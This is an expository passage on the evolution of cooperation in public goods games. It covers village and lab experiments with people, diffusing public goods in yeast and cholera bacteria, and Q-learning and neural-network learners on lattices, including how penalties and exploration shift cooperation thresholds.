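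*Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (2025) reports on public goods games in 134 Honduran villages, where people played ten rounds in fixed groups of five with no links between groups. Some groups settled on lasting high contributions and others on lasting low ones. Copying the best earner would drive contributions in every such group to zero. The persistent high groups suggest that people instead adjusted to what the others in their group contributed, which can keep contributions high as well as lower them. Averages usually hide such differences. Perc and colleagues describe a comparison across 15 countries in which average contributions declined over time almost everywhere.

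Large groups do not always cooperate less than small ones. In 1994 Mark Isaac, James Walker and Arlington Williams compared groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100 people. To make the largest groups practical, they let each round last several days and rewarded students with extra course credit. When each token contributed returned 0.30 to every member, groups of 40 and 100 contributed a larger share of their tokens than groups of 4 and 10. At a return of 0.75, group size made little difference.

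With the return kept at 0.30, r rises from 1.2 in a group of four to 30 in a group of 100, so each token produces a far larger total benefit in the large group. Larger groups also cooperate more easily in the lattice simulations when r/n stays fixed. The causes must differ, because these students had no neighbours in other groups to learn from. People may care about the total benefit, which would also fit Barcelo and Capraro's finding that group size has the opposite effect when the total benefit is fixed.

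Local ties can support cooperation in a large group. In an experiment by Hauser (2016), groups averaging 39 people contributed to a common pool, and after each round everyone played one Prisoner's Dilemma with each of two neighbours on a ring. This let people reward or punish their neighbours for what they had done in the large group, and the large group kept cooperating.

The opposite can happen when local and global goods compete for the same contributions. *Social identity and cooperation co-evolve in a multilevel public goods game* (2025), an experiment with 1,401 people recruited online, found that the option to cooperate locally reduced global cooperation, and that larger rewards for global cooperation restored it. Neighbours in this experiment offered an alternative to the large group, whereas in the earlier one they enforced contributions to it.

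Easley and Guilfoos (2026) registered a further experiment in June 2026, in *Cooperation in a Public Goods Game Across Network Structures*. It randomly assigns people to different networks and restricts what they know about the other members of their group.

### Microbes and goods that diffuse

Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues limit their conclusion to people and add that networks may still matter for microbes. Baker's yeast, a standard example, secretes the enzyme invertase, which splits sucrose outside the cell into sugars that cells can absorb. In 2009 Jeff Gore, Hyun Youk and Alexander van Oudenaarden found that a cell captures only about 1 per cent of the sugar it releases, while the rest diffuses away. Producers and non-producers still coexisted in well-mixed cultures. The small private share benefits producers greatly when sugar is scarce, which makes this a snowdrift game like the earlier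 ones with diminishing returns.

In a public goods game, a contribution benefits only the group, but some of a diffusing good reaches cells far away. In 2013, Benjamin Allen, Jeff Gore and Martin Nowak worked out how this affects producers. The random-walk method used earlier to compare copying rules gives their result.

Suppose cells fill a large lattice and a producer gives up c to release a good worth r·c in total. Each molecule of the good starts at the producer. At each site, the cell either takes it up or lets it move to a random neighbouring site. Let φ₀ be the share of the good that ends up with its producer, and φ₁ the average share that ends up with each of the producer's neighbours. Cells die at random and a neighbour's offspring fills the gap, as under death-birth updating.

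In the earlier calculation, the chance of finding a cooperator falls between m and m + 1 steps from a cooperator by d times the chance that a random walk is back at its start after m steps. A molecule also moves at random, so adding up these differences over all its possible paths yields φ₀ and φ₁. The payoff lead of a producer over its rivals, who are two steps away, is

π(0) − π(2) = d[r·c(φ₀ + φ₁) − c]

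and under weak selection producers spread when

r(φ₀ + φ₁) > 1

The ordinary games are special cases. With groups of five and the single-group payoff, the producer and each neighbour receive a fifth of the output, so r must exceed 5/2. With the all-groups payoff, the producer receives 5/25 of its total output and each neighbour 2/25, so r must exceed 25/7. Both values match the earlier thresholds.

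The formula also shows how diffusion affects cooperators. The next table gives the shares on a flat sheet of cells, where each cell has four neighbours. It also gives the r that producers need there and in a single row of cells, where each cell has two neighbours.

| Average moves before a cell takes up the good | Producer keeps | Each neighbour gets | r needed, flat sheet | r needed, single row |
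|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 54% | 7.3% | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 9 | 15% | 5.0% | 5.1 | 2.7 |
| 99 | 2.1% | 1.1% | 30 | 7.6 |

The farther the good diffuses, the more of it goes to cells that are no more likely than average to be producers, while competition for each vacant site stays just as local. In a single row of cells, a diffusing molecule returns to its starting point far more often than on a sheet, so producers can succeed at a lower r. Allen, Gore and Nowak conclude that slow diffusion, little decay of the good, and colonies that extend in fewer dimensions all favour producers.

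If one cell's offspring instead competed directly with its neighbour, as under pairwise comparison, only the producer's own share would count, so r·φ₀ would have to exceed 1. On a flat sheet with an average of nine moves, this raises the required r from 5.1 to 6.9. The calculation also assumes that the good is always worth the same, but in the yeast its value varies.

In 2013 David Van Dyken and colleagues set up a Prisoner's Dilemma between two strains of baker's yeast, one of which used some of its own resources to produce a shared good. When the population could not expand, the producers' share of it fell. When colonies grew outwards across a surface, the strains separated into sectors, and the producers' sectors advanced faster and overtook the defectors' sectors beside them.

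Clustering is only part of the explanation. Taylor calculated that living among relatives gives no net benefit if the extra offspring displace one another. At the edge of a growing colony, the offspring move into empty ground instead, so producers can grow faster without displacing one another.

In 2014 Knut Drescher and colleagues studied the cholera bacterium, which secretes enzymes to digest chitin, a tough material in crustacean shells. They found two conditions under which producers escape exploitation. Cells can build thick biofilms, which keep the digested food near the cells that produced it, or flowing liquid can carry the dissolved food away before non-producers reach it. Both shorten the distance over which a producer feeds others, which agrees with the prediction that range matters. However, the flow also wastes some of the food, which on its own would make producing less worthwhile.

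### Programs that learn from their own rewards

A reinforcement learner compares the rewards that its own actions have brought, whereas a copying player compares itself with another player. In Q-learning, a common method, a program estimates how much reward each action leads to in each situation, corrects the estimate after every round, and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. It also tries other actions now and then, so cooperation can reappear after it has died out, which is impossible when players only copy.

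Copying better earners and trying both actions can lead to opposite choices in the same position. On the square lattice, with the all-groups payoff, c = 1 and r = 4.3, a cooperator at a straight border with defectors earns 10.5 and the defector facing it earns 6.0. A defector that copies better earners would therefore switch, but it would then earn only 5.3. Whatever its neighbours do, a cooperator contributes 5 across its five groups and gets back only 4.3 from that contribution. A learner that tries both actions will therefore prefer to defect.

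A learner that considers just its immediate reward contributes only when r exceeds 5, the group size, and the lattice does not lower this threshold. It could still cooperate at a lower r if it learned that its neighbours respond to what it does.

In *LMFPPO-UBP*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested more elaborate programs on a lattice of 200 × 200 players. All the players share one neural network, which takes as input a player's current strategy, how many of its neighbours cooperate and how common cooperation is overall, and outputs the player's probability of cooperating. The training method, proximal policy optimisation, makes actions more likely if they brought more reward than expected, in small steps to keep learning stable. Future rewards count almost as much as immediate ones. One version of the network also receives the average strategy of a player's neighbours as a separate input.

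Without any change to the payoffs, both versions defected completely when r was 4.9 or less and cooperated completely from about 5.1. At exactly r = 5, where contributing does not change a player's own payoff, the results varied widely across 50 runs. Cooperators averaged around 50 per cent with the extra input and around 40 per cent without it. The players had all the information they needed to reciprocate and gave future payoffs a high weight, but they did not learn to cooperate at lower values of r.

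Yang and colleagues then added a penalty. A defector loses p for each of its cooperating neighbours, and nobody pays for the punishment. This changes what a learner gains by cooperating. With j cooperating neighbours, the gain is

r − 5 + p·j

A network that has not yet learned anything cooperates about half the time, so a typical player starts with two cooperating neighbours. Cooperating then pays immediately if r exceeds 5 − 2p. This simple estimate comes close to what the programs did:

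| Penalty p per cooperating neighbour | Cooperating pays above r = 5 − 2p | Programs cooperated from about |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.1 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| 0.3 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| 0.7 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 0.9 | 3.2 | 3.6 |

The penalty accounts for the whole reduction in the threshold. Yang and colleagues call it a rule of the game and distinguish it from reward shaping, which adds terms to a program's reward to steer its learning. The distinction makes no difference to the learner, because the penalty enters the reward in the same way as the payoff. Large penalties made the outcome erratic. With p = 1.1, the programs cooperated fully at r = 3.0 and not at all at 3.1, and cooperation recovered at higher values.

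The starting pattern had little influence. With p = 0.5 and r = 4.5, all players were cooperating within 30 training steps, whether the lattice began as a random mix, as two halves or with defectors only. At r = 4.0, cooperation disappeared within 100 steps from all three starts.

A comparison at r = 4.3, starting with cooperators on one half of the lattice and defectors on the other, separates the contribution of the lattice from that of the penalty:

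| Rule | Penalty | Cooperators at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Copying by pairwise comparison | none | about 68% |
| Q-learning | none | about 45% |
| Shared network with neighbour input | none | 0 |
| The same network | p = 0.5 | 100% |

In a large well-mixed population, copying would lead to no cooperation at this r, so the 68 per cent is due to the lattice. The shared network's gain came entirely from the penalty. Yang and colleagues present the last row as an improvement on the other methods, but players using those methods faced no penalty. The 45 per cent for Q-learning is harder to interpret. Cooperation rose smoothly with r and never became universal, and without a version in which neighbours change, it is impossible to tell how much of it came from the lattice and how much from random exploration.

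Exploration alone can raise cooperation. Yang and colleagues gave the network a bonus for keeping its choices unpredictable, and when they raised this bonus to ten times its usual value, cooperation appeared from r = 4.5 without a penalty. Some of this cooperation may be random, since a player rewarded for unpredictability will sometimes contribute even when defecting earns more.

*Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity* simulated 100 players who learned from their own rewards over 50 rounds. With two neighbours and a benefit-to-cost ratio of 6, they cooperated more when neighbours were fixed than when they were reshuffled, just as people did on the ring. With a ratio of 2, fixing neighbours had no such effect. A likely reason is that a cooperator with one cooperating neighbour receives 6 and pays 2 at the higher ratio, which is good enough to repeat, but only breaks even at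 the lower one. The human results on the ring therefore don't require anyone to copy a better-earning neighbour.

Other work on such learners finds little or no effect of the network. *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin* uses aspiration learning, in which players repeat an action that earned more than they hoped for and become less likely to repeat one that earned less. This produces the moody behaviour seen in the experiments, and the network barely affects the results. *Aspiration dynamics generate robust predictions in heterogeneous populations* reaches a similar conclusion by theory for a large class of networks, and suggests this may be because players ignore what their neighbours earn. It proposes experiments that control whether people can see each other's payoffs, to find out when they copy others and when they judge by their own results.
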